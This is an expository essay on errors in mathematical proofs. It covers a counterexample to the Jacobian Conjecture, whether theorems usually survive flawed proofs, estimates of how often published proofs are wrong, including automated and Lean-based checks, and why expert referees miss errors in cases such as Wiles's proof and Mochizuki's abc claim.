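Near the origin the map is almost (z, y, 2x), which has determinant −2, and a short calculation gives −2 at every other point too. If the conjecture were true, no two points could have the same image. Three do:

| | (0, 0, −1/4) | (1, −3/2, 13/2) | (−1, 3/2, 13/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | 1 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| v | 4 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
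| f₁ | −1/4 + 0 = −1/4 | −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 | −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 |
| f₂ | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 | −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0 | 3/2 − 39/8 + 27/8 = 0 |
| f₃ | 0 − 0 − 0 = 0 | 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0 | −2 − 9/2 + 13/2 = 0 |

Van den Essen (2026), in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, gives another way to see that the map cannot be undone, using the fact that f₃ factors as x(2 − 3xy − x²z). If polynomial formulas could undo the map, substituting them into f₃ would give a single variable, but this substitution cannot turn a product of two non-constant polynomials into a single variable. The determinant is the laborious part to check by hand, but Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked the counterexample in the proof assistant Isabelle within a day or so of the announcement.

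The same map refutes the conjecture in every higher dimension, because one can add variables and leave them unchanged. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, has since built maps in each of these dimensions that send as many points as one likes to a typical image point. These results do not settle the two-variable case. Van den Essen's method shows one reason the example does not simply reduce to two variables. The natural two-variable starting point is x + x²y, which also factors but has degree 3, and a 1955 theorem of Arne Magnus implies that no two-variable counterexample can have a component of prime degree.

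The general conjecture is false, but Kraus's and Bartenwerfer's proofs both concern the two-variable case, so the theorem they stated may still turn out to be true.

### Do most wrong proofs have true conclusions?

Several people who know the mathematical literature well have thought that a theorem usually survives the failure of its proof. Ralph Boas, who edited *Mathematical Reviews*, reportedly said that most of the new results in the papers reviewed there were true, but that perhaps half of the proofs were wrong. Branwen reaches a similar view after collecting many cases, and finds it surprising because in other fields, such as psychology, an effect often shrinks or vanishes when researchers repeat a badly designed study with better methods.

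The survey's most striking example is a story from the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota. When German publishers were preparing Hilbert's collected papers, they found so many errors that they hired Olga Taussky-Todd to correct them. In three years, she corrected all but one of the papers without major changes to the theorems. The exception was a supposed proof of the continuum hypothesis, which says that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen later showed that the usual axioms can neither refute nor prove it.

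This is weaker evidence than it looks. Richard Hamming published Boas's remark in 1998, about half a century after Boas had been an editor, without a count. Hilbert was an exceptional mathematician, and others had used many of his theorems for decades before Taussky-Todd checked them. "Without major changes" could also cover theorems that were false as Hilbert stated them and needed an extra condition. Branwen describes the survey as anecdotal.

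*Proof errors*, a list kept by the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein, gives a different impression. It concentrates on recent cases, and at least seven entries report either a counterexample or a working attack on a system that was supposedly proved secure. In 2002, for instance, Amnon Neeman refuted a 1961 theorem in algebra that many people had used. In October 2026 the AI company Axiom Math published counterexamples to more than 30 claims in the literature on the classification of finite simple groups, though not to the classification itself.

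In four more entries, the people reporting the error didn't know whether the theorem was true. One is Semyon Alesker's 2007 retraction of a theorem published in the *Annals of Mathematics*. Another concerns a 2010 result in quantum information theory. In 2024 Ludovico Lami, and separately Masahito Hayashi and Hayata Yamasaki, published new proofs of it. Bernstein did not choose the cases at random either, so we can't estimate a rate from the list. It does show that false theorems are not limited to a few historical curiosities.

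If theorems do usually survive, one plausible reason is that mathematicians seldom believe a statement only because of its proof. They have also tried examples, proved special cases and seen how the statement fits with other results, and that evidence remains when a step of the proof fails. Branwen suggests something similar, along with a trained sense of which statements are elegant enough to be true, but admits to having no real explanation. The failure of the Kapranov–Voevodsky theorem also fits this account, because its authors had skipped the simple case.

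Much of a flawed proof can also often be saved by weakening a claim. Voevodsky needed only a weaker lemma, and Heawood used much of Kempe's argument to prove that five colours are enough. Some of the "wrong" proofs in these collections are wrong only by later standards. Early calculus relied on infinitely small quantities that nobody could define consistently, and mathematicians later rebuilt it with nearly all of its results intact. Counting each of those results as a wrong proof with a true conclusion makes survival look very common, but it is little evidence of what happens when a modern proof contains a definite mistake.

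The way errors are found could explain much of the pattern, even if mathematicians have no special insight. False statements are easier to catch than flawed proofs of true ones, because someone can find a counterexample or derive something absurd. This removes false theorems before publication, but after publication it makes them a larger share of the known errors.

Some invented numbers show how large both effects could be. Suppose mathematicians write 100 wrong proofs, half of them for true statements and half for false ones. Before publication, they and their colleagues catch 40 of the false statements but only 10 of the bad proofs of true ones. Of the 50 wrong proofs that are published, 40, or 80 per cent, have true conclusions. Now suppose readers later find nine of the ten false theorems but only eight of the 40 bad proofs of true ones. Just under half of the 17 known wrong proofs then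 have true conclusions, compared with 80 per cent of all the published ones. So we cannot infer from a list of known errors what share of wrong proofs have true conclusions unless we also know how likely each kind of error was to be found.

Mathematicians also put uneven effort into settling a theorem after someone finds an error in its proof. They spent decades trying to repair Dehn's lemma because so much depended on it, but they may never settle whether an obscure theorem is true. They also tend to work harder at proving a conjecture than at refuting it. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* names the Jacobian counterexample as the most notable of several AI refutations of statements that people had been trying to prove. The counterexample was easy to check but hard to find. Tao calculates that 1,329 coefficients of the determinant must vanish, while a general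 polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust, so a blind search would have had little chance. Until someone finds a counterexample, a false theorem with a broken proof looks much like a true one with a broken proof. In 1985, mathematicians knew about the gap in Plemelj's proof but Bolibrukh had not yet found his counterexample, so Plemelj's theorem was in the same position as Dehn's lemma had been in 1940.

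## How often are published proofs wrong?

Nobody knows how often published proofs are wrong. In the most careful count so far, a third of the papers had serious errors, but the count covered only 84 papers, nearly all from one branch of algebra. Automated systems have since checked tens of thousands of papers for errors. The share they flagged varies by field and reaches about 10 per cent, but experts have confirmed very few of the flags.

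Collections of known errors cannot give an error rate. To measure that rate, someone has to choose a set of papers, decide what counts as an error, and check every paper.

### Lamport's count

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport made the first such count in the early 1990s, using reviews that the algebraist George Bergman had written for *Mathematical Reviews*, which publishes short reviews of published papers. By Lamport's account, Bergman was one of the few reviewers there who read the papers carefully. Bergman showed Lamport the 51 reviews he had written by then, and Lamport judged that 17 of them, a third, reported an error.

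*Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers* (Lamport, 2022) defines an error as an incorrect statement, in a proof or a result, that the author believed to be correct. This excludes misprints, and Lamport also left out mistakes that were easy to correct.

For about ten years Lamport misquoted his own figure. He told audiences that a third of published papers contain incorrect theorems, when he had counted incorrect proofs as well. Lamport (2019), in *Errors in Proofs*, apologized for this and extended the count to all 84 reviews that Bergman had written:

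| | First 51 reviews | All 84 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with an error in a proof or result | 17 (33%) | 28 (33%) |
| Papers with an incorrect result | 8 (16%) | 11 (13%) |

Two of the first eight incorrect results were wrong because they relied on other papers in which Bergman had also found errors. The remaining 17 of the 28 papers each had a serious mistake in a proof, but Bergman did not report that the result was false. This fits the view that theorems are usually true even when their published proofs are wrong, although some of these 17 papers' results may be false too.

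The main weakness of the sample is that one person, Bergman, reviewed all 84 papers, and they were all in his own field, ring theory, which studies number-like systems with addition and multiplication. Lamport knows of no reason why other fields should be very different, but he has no data on them. Even if the papers were a random sample of mathematics, the 95 per cent margin of error would put the true rate between about 24 and 44 per cent for errors of either kind, and between about 7 and 22 per cent for incorrect results. Bergman may also have missed some errors, which would make the true rates higher.

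Lamport's definition also depends on guessing what an author believed. He is reassured that he got the same total when he reclassified the first 51 reviews about 25 years later. But the second time, he found one review borderline and counted it as error-free to match the original total. He has invited others to classify the reviews independently.

### Published corrections

Another approach is to count the corrections that journals print. Lamport found only one earlier paper with relevant data, a 2013 study by Joseph Grcar of how often mathematics papers receive a published correction. Grcar warned that authors report few errors this way, so the correction rate is at best a minimum for the error rate. Retractions have the same limitation. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports three retractions, over a sign error, among the 722 papers that OpenAI had released a month earlier.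 That count includes only what readers had found by then.

Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, agrees that mathematicians rarely correct mistakes in public, even when specialists know about them. Castillo-Ramirez, a mathematician at the University of Guadalajara, used AI to check a few dozen published papers over several months. The AI flagged mistakes in five papers, and the mistakes in all five turned out to be real. One of the five was a 2023 paper that Castillo-Ramirez co-wrote, and the mistake was in a section that had seemed doubtful for some time.

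If "a few dozen" means between 36 and 60, 8 to 14 per cent of the papers had a confirmed mistake. The papers were not a random sample, and Castillo-Ramirez describes checking only the ones the AI flagged, so the others may contain mistakes too.

### Rivin's automated analysis

Rivin (2025), in *From Euler to Today*, applied an automated system to more than 37,000 papers from arXiv, the site where mathematicians post preprints. The system wrote a referee's report on each paper and suggested what level of journal it suited. It reported errors in these proportions:

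| Field | Papers | Papers with a reported error |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical analysis | 23,761 | 2,271 (9.6%) |
| Geometric topology | 13,209 | 862 (6.5%) |
| Category theory | 93 | 0 |

It also reported errors in works by Leonhard Euler, Peter Gustav Lejeune Dirichlet and living winners of the Fields Medal.

The paper's abstract does not define an error or mention any check of the flags by human experts. Without such a check, the percentages measure how often the system objects to a paper, which may be very different from how often papers are wrong. Let *p* be the share of papers that really contain an error, *s* the share of those that the system flags, and *a* the share of sound papers that it flags by mistake. The share it flags altogether is

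f = s·p + a·(1 − p), which gives p = (f − a) / (s − a).

For numerical analysis, f is 9.6 per cent. Here is the true error rate for three invented pairs of values for *s* and *a*:

| Faulty papers flagged (s) | Sound papers flagged (a) | True error rate (p) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 5% | 10% |
| 25% | 1% | 36% |

So Rivin's figure is compatible with an error rate well below Lamport's or slightly above it. The category theory result has the same problem. At the rate for geometric topology, the system would have flagged about six of the 93 papers. Rivin suggests that category theory is easier for automated analysis, but the system may instead have been unable to recognize mistakes there.

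### Google DeepMind's Formal Papers

In early December 2026 Google DeepMind released *Formal Papers*, a much more detailed kind of check. The AI model Gemini 4 rewrote the definitions, theorems and proofs of research papers in Lean, which then checked every step. Noles, in *DeepMind turned 28,000 papers into code*, gives a total of 27,939 papers in mathematics and computer science, 94 per cent of them from 2020 or later. But miho, in *Google DeepMind obrací role a nechává AI prověřovat lidskou matematiku*, gives a total of 25,031 and points out that some are preprints.

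The most serious flag is a section headed "Refuted Key Results". *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (新智元, 2026) explains that when Gemini could not prove a statement as it had written it in Lean, it sometimes looked for a counterexample instead and had Lean check that. According to Noles, 1,109 papers have such a section, 4.0 per cent of the total. The share is 2.1 per cent in mathematics and 5.9 per cent in computer science, so about 300 of the 1,109 are mathematics papers.

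Miho also reports about 4 per cent, and that 75 per cent of papers have remarks about differences in wording or other smaller points. Neither count separates papers whose result is true but whose proof has a faulty step.

A refutation in Lean disproves the statement that Gemini wrote, which may not be the statement in the paper. Suppose a paper says on its first page that all its graphs are connected, and a later theorem just says "graph". If Gemini misses that assumption, it can refute the theorem with a disconnected graph, and Lean will accept the refutation. Gemini may also have worked from an old version of a paper that the authors have since corrected.

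Google DeepMind warns on the project's front page that, although Lean has checked the formal proofs, the match between the informal and formal statements is among the things that "remain experimental and require human verification". The entries that 新智元 describes have two labels, which indicate that an AI agent reviewed the entry and that nobody has contacted the authors. In *PaperFormalizer*, Blanchet (2026) describes a tool for formalizing one's own papers and argues that only the author knows what a statement is intended to mean. The tool therefore stops and asks whenever a statement has more than one reading.

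Some of the proofs also depend on results that Lean has not checked. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with AI* (2026) explains that where Lean's libraries lack a proof of a well-known theorem, the project adds the theorem as an axiom and records the addition. If Gemini stated one of these axioms wrongly, Lean could accept a false proof or a false refutation.

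The flagged papers differ greatly in how much is wrong with them. Several theorems in one paper on Bayesian learning assume that a loss function (a measure of how badly a model fits its data) reaches its minimum. But a function can approach 0 without reaching it, as e^(−x) does when x grows. Gemini found this error, added the missing condition, and proved the corrected theorems. By most standards the error would be repairable, although the original theorems are false as written.

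Miho describes two cases that look worse. In a 2025 *Journal of Modern Dynamics* paper, certain averages are supposed to approach 1, but in Gemini's counterexample their real part stays at one half. Gemini proposed a repair for that step but flagged other problems that it could not fix. The other paper, from the refereed computer science conference ICALP, adds a rule to a system of proof rules and claims that this makes the system more powerful. According to Gemini, the new rule already follows from the old ones, which would undermine three of the paper's claims, and Gemini offered no repair. Miho does not report a response from either paper's authors.

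One author, Zeilberger (2026), has confirmed a smaller mistake in one of his own papers. The collection's note on the paper identifies a faulty step in the proof of a lemma and gives an easy fix. Zeilberger called the mistake "obvious in hindsight". The lemma is true, and he suspects that the referees read the passage too quickly because they believed the lemma. A mistake like this does not refute a result, so the 4 per cent should not include it. If such mistakes are common, the share of papers with a faulty proof could be much higher than 4 per cent, even if every refutation is correct.

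The papers without a refutation may also contain errors. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) points out that an AI can change the meaning of a text while translating it, so Lean's acceptance of the translation does not show that the original proof was right. Gemini may have silently repaired a bad step or proved a slightly different theorem. None of the files contains Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, so papers that Gemini could not finish, perhaps because the proof was broken, are presumably absent.

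### Why the figures differ

Much of the difference comes from what people count as an error. *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026) describes a late-2025 study that used a checker based on GPT-5 to look for objective errors in papers from leading AI conferences and journals. The checker flagged at least one error in 99.2 per cent of the papers, and an average of 4.7 per paper. But it reported errors serious enough to affect how someone reads the results in only 30.8 per cent of papers at the NeurIPS conference and 23.8 per cent at ICLR, another conference. The papers were about AI rather than mathematics, but just over half of the flagged errors were in mathematics or formulas.

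Boas's remark that perhaps half of the proofs were wrong is similarly ambiguous. A reader's comment on Shape of Code's *What is the error rate for published mathematical proofs?* traces what may be the same remark to a 1983 book by Gila Hanna. In the book, an unnamed former editor of *Mathematical Reviews* estimates that about half the proofs "were incomplete and/or contained errors". This is a much weaker claim, because nearly every informal proof is incomplete in some sense.

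The checkers also make different mistakes. Bergman was an expert reading papers in his own field, so he probably raised few false alarms, but he may have missed errors in long calculations. An automated system can check every line of thousands of papers, but it can misread a definition or convention that any specialist would know. False alarms make the measured error rate too high, and missed errors make it too low. For the large automated counts, nobody has published enough checks of the flagged errors to show which effect is bigger.

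None of the samples represents published mathematics as a whole. Rivin's comes almost entirely from two fields, and Formal Papers is mostly recent work, about half of it computer science. Both include preprints, and referees may have later caught errors in some of them, so their rates could be higher than the rate for published papers even if every flag were correct.

Counts based on public records leave out errors that nobody announces. An author may even fix a mistake in a later paper without drawing attention to it. Lamport's count partly avoids this problem because Bergman reported what he found in each paper, whether or not the journal printed a correction.

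### Bernstein's proposal

Bernstein, the cryptographer who keeps the list of proof errors, has proposed a way to measure the error rate properly. In *Proofs*, he suggests asking people who call errors in proofs rare whether they mean 20 per cent or 40 per cent, and what their evidence is. He would also ask them how often anyone has checked proofs carefully, how many of the errors found were ever announced, and how many of those announcements they have seen.

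Bernstein (2025) proposes to specify a pool of papers and determine, with high assurance, an interval that contains the pool's true error rate. He has begun with recent papers on algorithms for attacking cryptographic systems. Errors there matter in practice because people decide whether a system is safe partly by working out how long the best known attack would take. When he announced the plan, he said that the share of papers about attacks on cryptography that are wrong might be below 1 per cent or above 50 per cent.

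Some papers may remain undecided, so it is useful to report the error rate as an interval. Suppose checkers examine a pool of 100 papers, demonstrate an error in 20, establish that 65 are correct, and cannot settle the other 15. The error rate for the pool is then between 20 and 35 per cent. Settling any of these 15 papers narrows the interval. Specifying the pool before checking begins prevents anyone from adding a paper because it is notorious or leaving one out because it is tedious to check.

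The result would apply only to that pool, so papers in topology or number theory would need their own measurement. Papers about attacks are also unusual because their conclusions often depend on unproved assumptions as well as theorems, and either can be wrong.

The main obstacle has been time. Bernstein reports that writing computer-checked proofs for four of his own papers took a few weeks per paper. For one of them, he spent 15 days on proofs in Lean and 12 days on proofs of the same theorems in HOL Light, another proof assistant. At that speed, one person would need several years to do this for 100 papers. Formal Papers suggests that AI can now do much of this work, so the main limit may be the number of experts who can compare each formal statement with the paper. These experts could start with a random sample of a few hundred entries, including papers that Gemini did not flag. They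 could then estimate the numbers of false alarms and missed errors, which the automated counts don't provide.

### What the evidence supports

The evidence suggests that most papers contain at least one small slip, such as a wrong constant or an unstated condition. Part of that evidence is that 75 per cent of Formal Papers entries have remarks, but many of those remarks may be mistaken or trivial, so there is no reliable figure.

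The best figure for serious errors in a proof or a result is Lamport's one third (28 of 84 papers), which applies only to the papers Bergman reviewed. Given that figure and Castillo-Ramirez's five confirmed mistakes in a few dozen papers, it is hard to believe that the rate across mathematics is below 1 per cent, but the evidence does not support an upper limit.

By Lamport's count, 13 per cent of results are false as stated, while Formal Papers reports 2.1 per cent for mathematics. The second figure could be too high because of mistranslations, or too low because Gemini did not find every counterexample. The true rate could be between the two figures, but neither is reliable enough to treat as an upper or lower limit.

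These counts don't show how often a paper's main theorem is false and beyond repair, and the evidence doesn't support even a range for that rate. Lamport did not record how many of his 11 incorrect results were main theorems or how many could be repaired by adding a condition. The refutations in Formal Papers range from a missing condition to a construction that may not work at all.

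## Why do expert readers miss errors in long proofs?

Expert readers miss errors in long proofs mainly because they do not check every step. They decide what to check partly by who wrote the proof and how familiar the argument looks, so they may skip the part that contains the mistake. Greiffenhagen's interviewees estimated that a referee spends eight to ten hours on a paper, which is about ten to twelve minutes per page for a 50-page paper. Some referees spend far longer and still run out of energy, as the referees of Thomas Hales's 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture did.

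### Length

Suppose a proof has n steps, and each is sound with probability 1 − p, independently of the others. The whole proof is then sound with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance of a mistake in each step (p) | 100 steps all sound | 1,000 steps all sound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.0% | 90.5% |

Making a proof ten times longer raises the expected number of errors about as much as making its author ten times more likely to err at each step. Lamport found serious errors in a third of the papers he counted. If each paper had 200 steps (an invented figure), the chance of a serious error in each step would be about 1 in 500. At that rate, a proof of 100,000 steps would have about 200 serious errors on average, and would almost certainly have at least one.

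Mathematicians still rely on some proofs of roughly that length, partly because one bad step does not always ruin a proof. A step may have a second justification. If two independent justifications each have a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong, both are wrong 1 time in 10,000, and a proof with 100 such steps is sound 99 per cent of the time. Mathematicians can also repair bad steps. If they can repair nine out of ten, the theorem survives about as often as if bad steps were ten times rarer. Granville reports that many referees count on such repairs and tell the editor they don't need to see the corrected version.

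A second justification can also hide a mistake in the first. Isaac Newton gave two proofs of the same answer to a probability problem: a correct one that listed the cases and a more abstract one that was completely wrong. According to *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, the wrong proof misled readers for more than 250 years.

Real mistakes are not independent either, so the formula can be too pessimistic or too optimistic. For example, all 1,000 steps of a proof might use one definition that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. If nothing else can go wrong, each step still has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, but the steps all fail together or not at all. The proof is therefore sound 99.9 per cent of the time, while the formula gives 36.8 per cent.

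Having several readers check a proof is less effective when they tend to miss the same errors. Suppose each reader has an even chance of missing an error. Three independent readers will all miss it one time in eight, but three readers who always miss the same errors will all miss it half the time. Likewise, two justifications for a step are little better than one if both use the same faulty lemma.

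Experts may have missed the errors in Daniel Biss's papers because they shared a blind spot. One of the papers, in the *Annals of Mathematics*, developed ideas of Robert MacPherson, an editor of that journal. Its main result seemed plausible to the experts, but a mistake in Proposition 4.5 invalidated it. Other leading journals published papers by Biss with similar mistakes, although different experts had very likely refereed them. Granville wonders whether the experts think so much alike that they all accept what seems plausible.

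### Voevodsky's diagnosis

Vladimir Voevodsky, two of whose own papers had contained errors, told Nautilus that an argument is "hardly ever checked in detail" if it is hard to check, resembles arguments that readers know to be correct, and comes from an author they trust.

Each of these is a sensible reason to spend less time on a step. A good author makes fewer mistakes, a difficult step takes longer to check, and a familiar method has usually worked before. Readers also have little choice but to save time somewhere. *From Trust to Verification* (Simons Foundation, 2026) points out that no researcher can personally verify every result that new work depends on, so mathematicians rely on people they know and journals they trust. But readers all tend to spend less time on the same steps. Kempe's readers, for example, had a capable author and a method that did work for four neighbours.

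Familiarity can mislead even a careful reader. Granville describes a common mistake in which an author copies a theorem word for word from another paper but overlooks an assumption made many pages earlier. A referee who looks up the theorem will find that the wording matches. Granville adds that in the more abstract fields, definitions and the simplest arguments often get the least scrutiny. Kapranov and Voevodsky's theorem, for example, failed in the simple case, which neither of them had checked.

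One of Voevodsky's other examples was a 1986 paper by Spencer Bloch. *formal proofs* (Urban, 2014) found that it had 501 citations on Google Scholar. Searching those for the word "error" quickly turned up a 1990 paper in which Bloch admitted a mistake. Bloch had another proof by then but called it "too complicated to inspire confidence". A high citation count is therefore poor evidence that many people have checked a proof.

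According to *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (2026), a *Fortune* story reposted by QOSHE, the company Axiom Math used formal checking to find a gap in a 1976 economics proof by Robert Aumann, who had stated an assumption without proving it. Scott Kominers, who had taught the theorem dozens of times at Harvard, asked colleagues about the gap. They replied that it made sense and that Aumann knew about it.

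Voevodsky also blamed competition. A mathematician who works through every detail may lose the result to a rival, so many are tempted to publish early with details missing. Others then treat that paper as the standard and leave out a little more, and their students learn to do the same. He estimated that his own work was 5 per cent insight and 95 per cent checking. Few referees could spend nearly as much time checking somebody else's paper.

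### Experiments with short proofs

Mathematicians can disagree about a proof even when it is short enough to read in a few minutes. For *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs* (2013), Matthew Inglis, Juan Pablo Mejia-Ramos, Keith Weber and Lara Alcock showed 109 research mathematicians an argument that the integral of 1/x is ln x. With a suitable constant, the usual formula for the integral of xᵏ is

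(xᵏ⁺¹ − 1) / (k + 1)

This is undefined at k = −1, but it approaches ln x as k approaches −1. The argument takes that limit but omits the reason why the limit of the integrals must equal the integral of the limit.

Just over a quarter of the mathematicians judged the argument valid and the rest judged it invalid, so two picked at random would have disagreed about four times in ten. Applied mathematicians accepted it more often than pure mathematicians. Most who accepted it did not change their verdict after the researchers showed them an objection other mathematicians had raised. At least part of the disagreement was therefore about whether the missing explanation mattered, so the study does not show that a quarter of experts overlook errors.

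In an earlier study, *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (2012), Inglis and Alcock recorded readers' eye movements. Mathematicians looked back and forth between neighbouring lines more than undergraduates did, which suggests they were working out why one line follows from another. The mathematicians still sometimes disagreed about whether a short proof was valid.

In *On Mathematicians' Disagreements on What Constitutes a Proof* (2019), Weber and Jennifer Czocher asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments and found more agreement. The mathematicians disagreed about one that relied on a picture and one that relied on a computer, but strongly agreed that the arguments using standard methods were valid. The calculus argument may therefore have been unusually divisive.

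Direct evidence also supports Voevodsky's point about trusted authors. In *The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments* (2009), Inglis and Mejia-Ramos found that both students and researchers sometimes rated an argument as more persuasive when it carried an expert's name. They concluded that the name matters only when the reader is already unsure about the argument. Readers of long research proofs are often in that position.

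None of these studies measured how often experts miss a real error in a long proof. The evidence on that comes from individual cases.

### Wiles's proof

Andrew Wiles was a trusted author and his 1993 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was very hard to check, yet a referee's questions exposed a gap in about two months. According to Simon Singh's *Fermat's Last Theorem* (1997), Wiles submitted a manuscript of about 200 pages, and the editor, Barry Mazur, divided it among six referees. In late August one of them, Nick Katz, asked about a step that Wiles could not fully justify.

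At that step Wiles needed an upper limit on the size of an algebraic object called a Selmer group. He had extended a method developed by Victor Kolyvagin and Matthias Flach to get one, but had not shown that the extended method worked in every case he needed. Wiles announced the problem in December 1993, and he and Taylor found a way around it in September 1994.

Katz missed the gap in Wiles's proof during lectures, where a listener has to keep up with the speaker. A referee can stop at one line until the author explains it, but few papers are checked this closely. Wiles's proof had six referees because it was famous, while most editors ask for one technical report.

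The experts at the 1993 announcement had been much more forgiving. Granville remembers one of them remarking that Wiles had used a result known to be false, but that something similar should be true and provable. The person did not recall this when Granville asked later. That attitude was reasonable towards the plan of the proof, which did survive, but readers who took it would not have found the gap.

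### The quasithin case

A finite simple group is a finite system of symmetries that cannot be broken down into smaller ones, much as a prime number cannot be factored into smaller numbers. The classification theorem sorts them all into 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions. About a hundred mathematicians contributed to the proof, which runs to more than 10,000 pages in hundreds of papers.

The classification of the finite simple groups was still incomplete when Daniel Gorenstein, who had led the effort, announced in the early 1980s that it was done. The proof splits the groups into types, and nobody had finished the part on the type called quasithin. Geoffrey Mason had written about 800 pages on it but had neither completed nor published them. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith published a proof for the quasithin groups in 2004, in two volumes totaling about 1,200 pages.

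Close reading could not have found this gap, because no proof of the quasithin case had been published. Some specialists knew this. In a 2003 interview, Jean-Pierre Serre recalled asking group theorists about the case and hearing that it was not a gap, just something nobody had written up. Serre thought an unwritten proof was a gap. Mathematicians outside the field mostly had only the announcement to rely on.

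A smaller omission remained even after the 2004 volumes. The proof left out a case because an earlier calculation about the Mathieu group M₂₂, one of the 26 exceptions, was wrong. Koichiro Harada and Ronald Solomon supplied the case in 2008. The simple formula does not account for this kind of dependence, where everyone who trusted the calculation made the same omission.

According to Granville, Aschbacher has sometimes believed that the classification was complete and sometimes not, but has always been certain that it contains minor errors. He trusted the overall plan and expected that any failures would require changes to the proof, some of them substantial, but would not prevent a full classification. Axiom Math's counterexamples to claims in this literature, which are on Bernstein's list, are so far consistent with that view, because none of them refutes the classification itself.

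### Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture

The abc conjecture is about sums a + b = c, where a, b and c are positive whole numbers with no common factor. Let r be the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. For 5 + 27 = 32, those primes are 2, 3 and 5, so r = 30, which is less than c = 32. The conjecture is that c is rarely much larger than r. More exactly, for any exponent greater than 1, only finitely many such sums have c larger than r raised to that exponent.

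On 30 August 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki posted four papers in which he claimed to prove the abc conjecture. They ran to more than 500 pages, and Scientific American's *Math Mystery* reported that hardly anyone could judge them. Mochizuki had built a new theory, inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT), with its own language. According to Granville, he turned down requests for a more standard explanation and told other experts to study the theory from first principles. To do that, they would have had to put their own research aside for a long time without knowing whether the theory was right.

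Someone could still test Mochizuki's conclusion without mastering his theory. Vesselin Dimitrov derived a more usable version of the original result and found counterexamples. Mochizuki then weakened one claim slightly so that the counterexamples no longer applied. Long proofs often need small corrections, but this one was so small that people wondered whether the new version had counterexamples too.

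Finding a faulty step in Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture took years. Workshops in 2015 and 2016 did not bring acceptance, according to *easy as abc* (2022), a post on Richard Lipton's blog. Quanta Magazine (2018) quotes Frank Calegari's remark from December 2017 that mathematicians were reluctant to say the proof had a problem because they could not point to a definite error. A reader who gets lost in an unfamiliar theory cannot easily tell whether the fault is theirs or the author's.

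The dispute came to centre on the step from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12 in the third paper. Mochizuki outlines the purpose of this step in *On the Formalization of IUT* (2026). The argument concerns the height h of an elliptic curve, which measures how complicated the curve is. The step is meant to show that h and Nh are equal up to a small error E, where N is a large whole number. If they are, (N − 1)h is at most E, so h cannot be large.

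After a week of discussions with Mochizuki in Kyoto, Scholze and Stix concluded in *Why abc is still a conjecture* (2018) that "there is no proof". They argued that Mochizuki works with several copies of the real numbers, and that matching them up consistently requires allowing an error so large that the inequality no longer limits h. Mochizuki replied that they had oversimplified the theory. Kirti Joshi rejects both sides' arguments in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy* (2025). Joshi thinks the proof needs many different versions of a certain structure and that Mochizuki has not properly shown that even two exist.

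The dispute was still unresolved in 2026. Mochizuki wrote in April that the logic of the disputed part is simple and that his group had a skeleton of the last portion in Lean that was not ready for release. In Japan, Project LANA is trying to check the theory in Lean independently. In July, ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026) reported that the project was suspending judgment. Many of its members still could not see how Corollary 3.12 follows, and did not know whether the proof had a gap or they had not understood it deeply enough. The critic Peter Woit, in *ABC is Still a Conjecture*, says that mathematicians lost interest after 2018.

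The conjecture may be settled another way. On 7 December 2026, Levent Alpöge announced that he and a colleague had proved it with Claude, along with several other famous conjectures. Raw Story's *The world will never be the same* (2026) quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt as expecting the proofs soon, but Lausson's *C'est énorme pour la théorie des nombres* (2026) points out that the 41 files released so far contain only statements. A correct proof would show that Mochizuki's conclusion is true, but not that Corollary 3.12 follows from Theorem 3.11.

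### Do use and discussion make theorems reliable?

Three computer scientists, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis, argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that mathematicians trust theorems because of what other mathematicians do with them. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A new proof is a message to other people. The author tries it out on colleagues, who look for mistakes.
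2. If they find it interesting and believable, it spreads through talks and drafts, and then through a journal.
3. Readers restate it in their own terms, find other proofs, generalize it and use it in their own work.
4. A theorem that survives all this earns trust. Formal logic plays almost no part, because hardly anyone writes or reads fully formal proofs.

They were arguing against attempts to prove computer programs correct. They expected people to have little trust in such proofs, because the proofs are long and dull and each concerns a single program, so nobody would discuss or reuse them.

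Mathematicians come to believe a theorem largely by explaining it to one another and building on it. Publication did little to persuade mathematicians of Mochizuki's proof, because few people outside his circle could do either. Early in the dispute, Science News' *A theorem in limbo shows that QED is not the last word* argued that a theorem is not proven until the mathematical community is persuaded. By contrast, other mathematicians extended Wiles's methods and by 2001 had proved the full version of the conjecture about elliptic curves that he had proved in part.

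The view explains less well why accepted theorems are correct. Use can expose a false statement, as it did when Granville and Soundararajan extended the work of Goldston and Yildirim to an implausible result, but it is much less likely to expose a bad proof of a true statement. Mathematicians relied on the classification of finite simple groups for about twenty years before the quasithin case had a proof, and using the list led to nothing absurd because the list was right. Katz found the gap in Wiles's proof by reading it line by line, before anyone could use it.

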